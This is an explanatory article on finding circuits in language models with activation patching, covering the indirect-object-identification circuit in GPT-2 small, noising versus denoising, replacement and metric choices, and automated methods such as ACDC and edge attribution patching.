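# Activation patching for finding circuits in neural networks, and how to detect circuits that hold in only one setting

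## What is a circuit, and what would make one spurious?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its output. In language models, they often look for circuits, which are small sets of internal parts that together carry out one task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The main tool is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run of the network into another and records how the output changes. Researchers usually find and test a circuit on a single family of prompts, often a few sentence templates in English. A circuit can pass every test on those prompts, yet the same parts may not do the same job when the wording, format or language changes.

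### Transformers as graphs

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters used in much of the early circuit work, passes these vectors through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads followed by one MLP block, a small feed-forward network. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. A component reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes to the stream by adding its output. So at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, another linear map turns the final position's vector into a score,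 or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top guess for the next token.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions. If x stands for the residual vectors at all positions, a head adds

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

to the stream. Here A is the attention pattern, a table of weights for how much each position draws on each earlier one, and W_O W_V is a fixed linear map that acts on each position's vector separately. Where a head looks and what it copies are therefore separable, and some heads do nothing except change where other heads look.

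Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component splits into separate terms, one for each earlier component, which makes the model a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, with the token vectors at the start and the logits at the end, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. A researcher can replace a single edge by changing only the term that an early head contributes to a later head's input. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and roughly a million in models of seven or eight billion parameters. About 96% of the edges in GPT-2 small end at attention heads, because each head has three inputs and each input has its own edge from every earlier component. The three inputs are the query and key, which fix the attention pattern, and the value,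 which the head copies.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computational graph, together with the claim that it produces a given behaviour. To check the claim, a researcher knocks out everything outside the subgraph, for instance by replacing each outside component's output with its average over other prompts, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. This quantity is called faithfulness. Researchers usually also claim that the components carry out a particular algorithm, step by step. That second claim can be wrong even when they have found the right components.

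The graph doesn't define the task, either. Rai and colleagues point out that tasks are human concepts, which researchers represent with a dataset and never specify formally. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. The subgraph depends on how the researcher drew the graph, selected the edges and scored the result, so a task may have more than one circuit.

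### Indirect object identification

The best-studied example is a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should output "Mary". John, the subject, occurs twice, and Mary, the indirect object, occurs once. The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. They chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names, drop any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains.

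In 2022 Wang and colleagues reported that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads account for most of this behavior. They traced influence backwards from the output and sorted the heads into seven classes. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and write its position into the stream. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry that information to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads provide another way to detect the repetition, and negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer. Knocking out the regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the seventh class, backup name movers, took over. With everything outside the circuit knocked out, 87% of the full model's logit difference remained. Wang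 and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied the MLP blocks, and that a deliberate search had found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

### What counts as a setting

A setting, which many papers call an environment, is a family of prompts that share surface features such as template, format or language. The IOI prompt can move between settings in several ways:

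| What changes | Prompt | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary |
| Order of the names | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary |
| Wording | Mary and John had lunch at the office. Afterwards John handed an apple to | Mary |
| Names become labels | Person X and Person Y were at the store. Person Y gave an apple to Person | X |
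| Language | Quand Marie et Jean sont allés au magasin, Jean a donné une pomme à | Marie |

The experimenter decides how finely to divide settings. The 2022 dataset used fifteen templates, each with the names in either order. It covers thirty settings if each combination of template and name order counts separately, but only one if the setting is defined as a line or two of English with two English first names.

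It is harder to say what has to stay the same. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, formally requires that a predicate, meaning the property of the prompt that matters for the behaviour, stay fixed while language, script or style varies. But people can disagree about the predicate. Rai and colleagues include a passive version of IOI in which John "was given" a drink "by" someone, and the expected answer is still Mary. Choosing the name that occurs once still works, but Mary is now the giver. The passive is therefore a new setting for the same task if the predicate is "the name that occurs once", but a different task if the predicate is "the person who receives the drink".

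In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) raise the same difficulty by inserting a clause such as "Mary was happy" into the middle of the prompt, so that both names occur twice. Any reader can still tell that Mary gets the drink, but the rule of deleting repeated names now removes both and leaves no name to output. A report that a circuit "fails to transfer" means little unless we know which property the experimenter meant to hold fixed.

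### Three meanings of "spurious"

Researchers use "spurious" for different faults. One is that the circuit contains components with no real role in the behaviour. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Its method traces which signals cause a head to attend to a particular token, and it keeps far fewer of them than an earlier version did. For IOI, the average trace shrinks from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Removing only the signals that the new method selects pushes the head's attention to that token below a threshold, which suggests that many of the discarded components were spurious for that head's attention to the token. But a component that can be left out may still play a part in the behaviour. The backup name movers seem to do almost nothing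 in an intact model, and become important only once the regular name movers are removed.

Another fault, harder to catch, is to describe components as the general mechanism when they cause the behaviour through a surface cue. If Mary, the correct answer, came first in every IOI prompt, a head that copied the first name in the sentence would always be right. Removing the head would lower performance, and patching in its activation from a prompt about Alice and Tom would make the model output "Alice". Every causal test on those prompts would correctly confirm the head's importance, because it does produce the answer there. But if John came first, the same head would output "John". More careful patching on the original prompts would not reveal the fault, because patching identifies causes and the cue is a cause in that setting. Long is referring to this fault when he describes circuits that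 pass in one environment and fail across languages as spurious.

A circuit can rely on position without using a shortcut of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. In their linear fit to the logit difference, the position signal has more than twice the weight of the identity signal (2.31 against 0.99). But the position signal points to the earlier "John" wherever that is, so it works with the names in either order.

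"Spurious" can also refer to noise in the search. A graph with tens of thousands of edges may contain many subgraphs that perform about equally well, and a search algorithm typically returns one of them. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, with three independent extractions per condition. Repeated extractions from the same kind of input gave different edges, but the resulting circuits did the same computation. Rai and colleagues searched for circuits in two separate halves of the same kind of data and measured their edge overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the circuits. The overlap was 0.58, against about 0.03 for two random circuits of the same size. For circuits of equal size, 0.58 means that roughly a quarter of the edges in each are missing from the other, even though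 the searches differed only in which particular prompts they used. An edge found in only one circuit may well contribute to the computation, in a role that another edge could have filled. Its absence from the other circuit is therefore not evidence that the model computes differently in the two cases.

Only the fault involving surface cues takes a change of setting to detect. That fault gives us the most useful definition of a "spurious circuit", which is a circuit that passes its tests in one setting but does not support the general claim made about it.

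### Real circuits with a narrow scope

Because that definition includes a claim about the circuit, a circuit that works in only one setting may be entirely real but described too broadly.

A circuit that holds in only one setting can be real but described too broadly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, gave a small multilingual model, Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, sentence pairs that say what someone does now and what they did yesterday. The second sentence needs a changed verb in English ("walked" for "walk") but not in Chinese. One head that copies the verb was active about equally often in both languages. Another head, which promotes past-tense forms, was frequently active only in English, where the feed-forward layers also helped to mark the tense. A claim that these English-only parts are the model's general mechanism for past events would fail in Chinese. It would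 be strange to call the parts an artefact, though, because English requires the ending and something in the model has to supply it. It is more accurate to describe them as a mechanism for marking the English past tense.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports a related pattern for subject–verb agreement across 29 languages and five model families. The circuits partly overlap, and the amount of overlap depends more on whether the grammar requires the model to mark agreement openly than on which languages are involved. Long allows for such cases by testing a collection of circuits, one per environment, which he calls a mechanism class. The circuits may contain language-specific parts, as long as interventions on them have the same predicted effect in every environment.

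Whether a circuit is spurious or real but narrow depends partly on what people claim about it and partly on what the full model does outside the original setting. The imagined head that copies the first name is real too, and "copies the first name" would be a true description of it. If the model still answers "Mary" when John comes first, something else in it must be correcting or replacing that head, and the head is at most a piece of how the model does IOI. If the model switches to "John", the model itself relies on the shortcut. The circuit then describes the model correctly, and the mistake was to think that the model could do the task.

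A description of a circuit can fail on new prompts even when the circuit's components carry over, as happens when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small still prefers the right name on about 77% of such prompts, although their three-step rule gives no answer there. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on such prompts, they recovered all the heads of the published circuit, with some extra edges from the added words.

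## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching starts from two prompts on which a model behaves differently and measures how much of that difference depends on one component. For example, the clean prompt could be the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The prompts have the same length and differ in one token, so every activation in one run has a counterpart at the same position in the other.

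### Three runs of one model

The procedure takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt while the researcher saves the activations of the components under study, such as the output of each attention head.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
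3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean one. Every later component then computes as usual from whatever reaches it.

All three runs get the same score, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", even though "John" is the right answer to the corrupted prompt. Suppose this logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run. The normalised effect of the patch is then

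(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.0 / 4.0 = 50%.

A score of 50% means that patching in one activation closed half the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A component that makes no difference scores 0%, and one that fully restores the clean answer scores 100%. Scores can also fall outside that range. For example, the clean activation of a negative name mover makes the clean answer, "Mary", less likely, so patching it in gives a score below zero.

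A component can get a positive score without carrying the right information. If a patch damaged the model until it had no preference between the names, the logit difference would be 0 and the formula would give 25%. With clean and corrupted scores of 3.0 and −3.0, the same damage would give 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this and advise checking the two answers separately, to see whether "Mary" went up or "John" only came down.

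Researchers survey a whole model by repeating the patched run for every component and averaging the effects over many prompts. Zhang and Nanda used 500 IOI prompts, and counted a head in GPT-2 small as detected if its average effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. A head with a real but modest effect can go undetected by this test if a few other heads have very large effects, because those raise the standard deviation. Researchers can also patch more finely, at one token position or along a single connection between two components (path patching).

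### Noising and denoising

In the procedure above, called denoising, the researcher inserts clean activations into a corrupted run and looks for patches that restore the clean answer. In noising, the researcher inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run and measures how much of the clean behaviour disappears, calculated as (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, neither result implies the other.

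To see why, suppose two heads each send a later head the signal that "John" is the repeated name, and either signal is enough (an OR gate). Both signals are missing in the corrupted run, and restoring either one brings back the answer, so denoising finds both heads. Noising one head in the clean run doesn't change the output because the other head still sends its signal, so noising finds neither head.

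Now suppose the later head needs both signals, as in an AND gate. Noising either earlier head breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Denoising only one of them restores nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If the two signals add up instead, noising and denoising both attribute half the effect to each earlier head.

| How the two heads combine | Denoising one head restores | Noising one head removes |
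| --- | --- | --- |
| OR: either is enough | 100% | 0% |
| AND: both are needed | 0% | 100% |
| ADDER: contributions add | 50% | 50% |

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues used this asymmetry to classify edges. They search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then label edges found only by noising as parts of AND gates, edges found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and edges found by both as ADDERs. To check the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured the change in the model's output. For AND gates, removing one edge changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge changed it little. For ADDERs, removing a second edge added substantially to the change.

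The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are similar in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the edge counts roughly equal. They also found that OR gates typically join backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often join routes for different functions that the task requires. Most search methods use noising, so they are more likely to leave backup routes incomplete than other parts of a circuit.

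A component's depth in the network also affects its patching score. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompt is random words, noising finds the word vectors, the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution, so restoring the neuron makes restoring the head unnecessary. A component near the output can therefore score 100% in denoising even if it performs only the last step of the computation.

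Patching one component at a time, even in both directions, can also miss effects that exist only between two components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows this for idealised connections.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models. It gives the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect on the disease includes a direct effect and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a network, the change of prompt corresponds to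 the drug, and a component corresponds to the aspirin.

Their example was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this increase is the total effect. To measure a neuron's direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". To measure its indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and set the neuron to its value for "man", which is activation patching. In GPT-2 small, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, intervening on 10 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

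Activation patching measures the causal effect of a patch on a network's output. Vig and colleagues point out that a researcher can run the same prompt under any intervention, whereas medical trials have to compare groups because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Only the patch differs between the patched and unpatched runs, so it causes any change in the output.

In the IOI example, the total effect is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, and the head's indirect effect is 2.0. To measure the direct effect, we run the clean prompt with the head held at its corrupted value. If that run scores 2.5, the direct effect is 2.5 − (−1.0) = 3.5. The direct and indirect effects add up to 5.5, more than the total, because the head and the rest of the model are partly redundant. In the same run, noising (corrupting) the head lowers the score by 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, or 12.5% of the total effect,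 although restoring it recovered 50%.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that this gap has a general form. Denoising measures the effect that flows through the component alone. Noising measures that effect plus an interaction term:

interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted = 3.0 − 1.0 − 2.5 + (−1.0) = −1.5.

Here "denoised" and "noised" are the scores of the two patched runs, and the noising effect is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every component, and later nonlinear steps combine that information with the component's output. If the later computation is smooth, the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far changing the prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves.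 If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero.

How closely denoising and noising agree depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by each direction and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.996 for a subject–verb agreement task in which the prompts differ by one word in the singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names and 0.509 when it put in three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. The two directions can therefore rank heads quite differently when the corrupted prompt is very different from the original. The term "indirect effect" doesn't show which direction a paper reports, because Pearl's original definition corresponds to denoising, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that applies the term to noising.

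A second line of work arrived at the same intervention from logic and linguistics. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) intervened on a model's internal representations to test whether it had learned how negation interacts with entailment between words. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) swapped activations between runs, which they call interchange interventions, to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If that location's activation is replaced with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6), the hypothesis predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

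If the predictions hold for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds z, then the algorithm correctly describes the network's computation. This test is much stricter than recording a percentage because the swap has to produce the specific output the hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the definition to cases where the inserted activation comes from a run that already included a swap.

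Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied mediation analysis to factual recall, using a procedure they call causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", rather than using a second prompt, and then restored clean internal states one at a time. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Around that site, the contribution of MLP blocks peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

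### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers have several options for the replacement, and each removes something different:

| Method | Intervention | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | Overwrite the activation with zeros in a clean run | Everything the component contributes |
| Mean ablation | Overwrite it with its average over a dataset | Whatever makes this prompt differ from the average |
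| Gaussian noise | Add noise to key input vectors, then restore clean activations | Information about the noised words |
| Another prompt | Swap activations between two matched prompts | The difference between the two prompts |

Removing a component and patching it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose a component adds 5.0 to the logit difference on both prompts. Replacing its output with zero lowers the logit difference by 5.0, but patching in its activation from the other prompt changes nothing, because both activations have the same effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states a general theorem that the effect of patching depends on how much a component's activation differs between the prompts, while the effect of removal depends on its value on a single prompt, and neither quantity bounds the other without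 further assumptions.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend taking replacement activations from a second prompt rather than setting activations to zero. A second prompt lets the researcher vary one property while holding others fixed, and it tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces. Zero is not a special value for most components, so zeroing their activations may break the network for reasons unrelated to the task.

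In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with token replacement. They first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Like Meng and colleagues, they restored a window of several neighbouring MLP layers together. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with token replacement. Across different window sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. Restoring the layers together also gave a higher peak than adding up their individual effects, typically by at least 20%, so a peak in such a plot should be attributed to the whole window rather than to a single layer.

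Zhang and Nanda found some evidence in the IOI circuit about why noise behaves differently. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", this pattern held with the names' roles exchanged. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name, then recovered 104% of the logit difference under token replacement but only 49% under noise. Noise seems to have damaged the name movers' inputs in ways that repairing the S-inhibition heads couldn't fix.

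Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, token replacement rather than noise gave the sharper peaks, by up to a factor of four. Zhang and Nanda still recommended token replacement wherever a suitable matching token exists. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, following Meng and colleagues' tracing procedure on models that fill in masked words, and applies the normalised formula to probabilities.

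### How to score the output

The three usual metrics are the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's distribution over next tokens differs from the clean run's.

Probability is the most intuitive metric, but it distorts the size of effects. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to about 88%, but from 0.2% to only about 1.5%. The same contribution from a head can therefore look decisive or negligible depending on the token's initial probability. In Zhang and Nanda's factual recall experiments with token replacement, how much the subject's last token stood out depended heavily on the metric. The ratio of the summed effects at that token to those at the subject's middle tokens was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

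Scoring patches by probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely, because probability cannot go below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the model still gave the original answer a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Their threshold for detecting a negative head was a drop of about 0.027, so one of the two known negative name movers, which produced a drop of 0.022, went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and scoring by probability missed both heads, while scoring by logit difference still detected them.

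Both papers recommend the logit difference for locating components. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so contributions to the logit difference roughly add up, whatever its starting value. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises the logits of both names equally. This helps when studying how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", but a head that makes the model output a name at all, instead of "the" or "him", will score near zero even if the model relies on it heavily to complete the sentence.

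KL divergence would register such a head if the patch changed its output. It counts every departure from the clean distribution, in either direction, so a circuit cannot score well merely by leaving out the negative components. However, it also counts changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy, a fourth option, gives credit only when a patch pushes the right answer over a threshold. It can miss a head that contributes a third of the effect and give full credit to whichever head happens to push the answer over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra compute once the runs are done, and investigating any disagreement between them.

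### One prompt, two corruptions

The result depends on which words change, even when the direction, replacement method and metric are fixed. Zhang and Nanda tried two corruptions of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, denoising one head at a time and scoring by logit difference. The table labels each head by its layer, then its position in that layer, both counted from zero. The clean prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

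| Corrupted prompt | Heads that restore "Mary" | Their roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | One induction head, three S-inhibition heads, one name mover |
| When **Alice** and **Tom** went to the store, John gave an apple to | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | All three name movers |

Only head 9.9 appears in both rows. A researcher might conclude from the first experiment alone that the model mostly works out which name to avoid, or from the second alone that it mostly copies names. All the heads found in either experiment belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already described. Together, the experiments found nine of that circuit's 26 heads, counting the two negative name movers, which both detected.

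The first corruption leaves both names in the opening clause, so the corrupted run still has "Mary" to copy. It lacks the signal to avoid "John", and restoring that signal redirects the name movers to "Mary". The second corrupted run also lacks this signal, but its prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring the signal can at best send the name movers to "Alice" or "Tom". This is probably why the S-inhibition heads drop out of the results. The model needs both the signal and the name, as in an AND gate, and only the name movers' clean activations already contain "Mary". A head can therefore be missing from the results even though its activation differs between the two prompts.

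Activation patching always misses a component whose activation is the same in both runs. For example, a third corrupted prompt could be "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave an apple to". All the names differ from the original prompt, but the second name is still the one repeated. A head that signals only the position of the repeated name writes the same vector in both runs, so patching it has no effect, in either direction and under any metric. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry a signal for this position and a weaker one for the name's identity. Patching against this third prompt would change only the identity signal.

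The same holds for everything else the prompts share. These pairs are all in English, mention a shop and call for a name next, so patching between them doesn't show how the model recognises any of those features. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The experiment can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer is a country. This helps when exploring a model, because a narrow change isolates one step of the computation. To confirm a complete circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using a wide range of prompts that together vary everything the hypothesis mentions.

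A patching score therefore measures an effect on one metric, for one replacement, over one distribution of prompts. Averaging over 500 prompts makes the estimate more precise for similar prompts, but doesn't show what would happen on others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that if changing an activation makes a model refuse a request, the experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding will hold for new attempts to get around the model's refusals.

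Better-chosen prompts can sometimes distinguish two explanations that an earlier pair could not. Patching between the clean prompt and the third corrupted prompt does not show whether a head copies the first name in the sentence or the name that occurs only once. To find out, we can insert the head's activation from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" into the clean run. If the head copies the name that occurs once, it will still push towards "Mary", but if it copies the first name, it will push towards "John".

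## How do patching scores become a circuit?

A patching experiment gives a number for one component or one edge. To get from many such numbers to a circuit, a researcher has to decide which edges to score, how to combine the scores from different prompts, how many edges to keep and how to check the result. In 2023 Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the workflow that earlier circuit studies had in common. One of their examples is the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. With the later testing step added, the workflow runs as follows:

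1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a metric. For Greater-Than, the metric is the total probability of the endings above 17 minus that of the other endings.
2. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one. Here the start year becomes 1501, which gives the model no reason to avoid any particular ending.
3. Choose the graph. Its nodes can be heads and MLP blocks, individual neurons, or separate copies of each component for every token position.
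4. Score the edges by patching, and remove those that matter little.
5. Test whether what remains still produces the behaviour.

Researchers usually repeat this loop several times with slightly different prompts or a finer graph. The fourth step takes the most work, and most methods differ in how they carry it out.

### Following paths by hand

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by path patching, which measures how much one head (the sender) affects the output through its connection to a later head (the receiver). They first ran the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and saved the activations. Then they ran it on the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted value, and recorded the receiver's input. In this run they held every other head at its clean value so that the sender could not affect the receiver through them. In a last run on the clean prompt, they gave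 the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it compute as usual, and measured the logit difference.

The search starts at the logits. The heads with the largest direct effect on them include the name movers. The next round tests which heads affect the name movers' queries, which identifies the S-inhibition heads, and later rounds repeat this step back to the input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending the idea to any number of paths in any computational graph. But a person still has to decide after each round which heads to follow.

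### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated these rounds with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the edge's activation with the corrupted one and computes the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph. It deletes the edge for good if

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ,

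where G is the full model, H is the graph that remains at that point, e is the edge and τ is a threshold chosen in advance. If the divergence is already 0.050 and deleting an edge would raise it to 0.052, a threshold of 0.01 allows the deletion. Fifty deletions like that would raise the divergence by 0.1, so small losses can accumulate. Makou and colleagues state the rule without the subtraction, which makes τ a cap on the total divergence.

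The order in which ACDC tests edges can change the result. When two edges form an OR gate, it deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order affected their results.

On Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC was less dependable in other tests. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On IOI, it did better with KL divergence than with the logit difference, but on Docstring, a task about completing Python documentation, it did better with the task's own metric. Conmy and colleagues could tell which choices worked because they already knew the circuits,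 but a researcher studying a new task can't check the results this way.

ACDC is also slow because it needs a separate forward pass for every edge (*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, 2024). A model with a million edges would need about a million passes for each batch of prompts.

### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate experiments with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of corrupting an edge by

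score(e) = (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

where e_clean and e_corr are the vectors that the edge carries in the two runs, L is the metric, and the gradient ∂L/∂e comes from the clean run. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it assumes that L changes along a straight line as the activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value. Suppose an edge carries two numbers, which change by −0.5 and 2.0, and the gradient is 0.4 for one and −0.3 for the other. The score is (−0.5 × 0.4) + (2.0 × −0.3) = −0.8, a predicted fall of 0.8 in the logit difference.

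The method is fast because each edge's score is the dot product of the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input. Two forward passes give the change for every sender, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every receiver, so these three passes are enough to score every edge. KL divergence won't work as the metric. It is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

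EAP's estimates are rough. On the Docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the effects of patching the edges and found an R² of only 0.27. The fitted line had a slope of 0.53, which suggests that EAP overstated effects by a factor of about two. For the outlying edges they examined, the metric followed a curve whose slope at the clean end overestimated the total change.

EAP can also underestimate an edge's effect when the curve is flat at the clean end. Suppose a signal raises the logit difference one for one up to a value of 1, and has no further effect above that. The signal is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so patching in the corrupted value lowers the logit difference by 1. But EAP uses the gradient at the clean value, which is zero, so it gives the edge a score of zero.

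EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, addresses this by averaging the gradient over several inputs on the straight line between the corrupted and clean ones. These are blends of the two prompts' word vectors. With K steps, the score becomes

score(e) = (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/K) Σ ∂L/∂e at step k.

In the example, the gradient is 0 on half of the path and 1 on the other half. Its average is 0.5, so the score is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct.

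That calculation works because the signal moves evenly along the path. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that activations in a real network may barely move in one step and jump in the next, while EAP-IG weights every step equally. Their variant, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. They prove that when the branches of a computation add up, CEAP always ranks them in the order of their true effects, while EAP-IG can fail to. They also ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and the two methods used similar amounts of compute.

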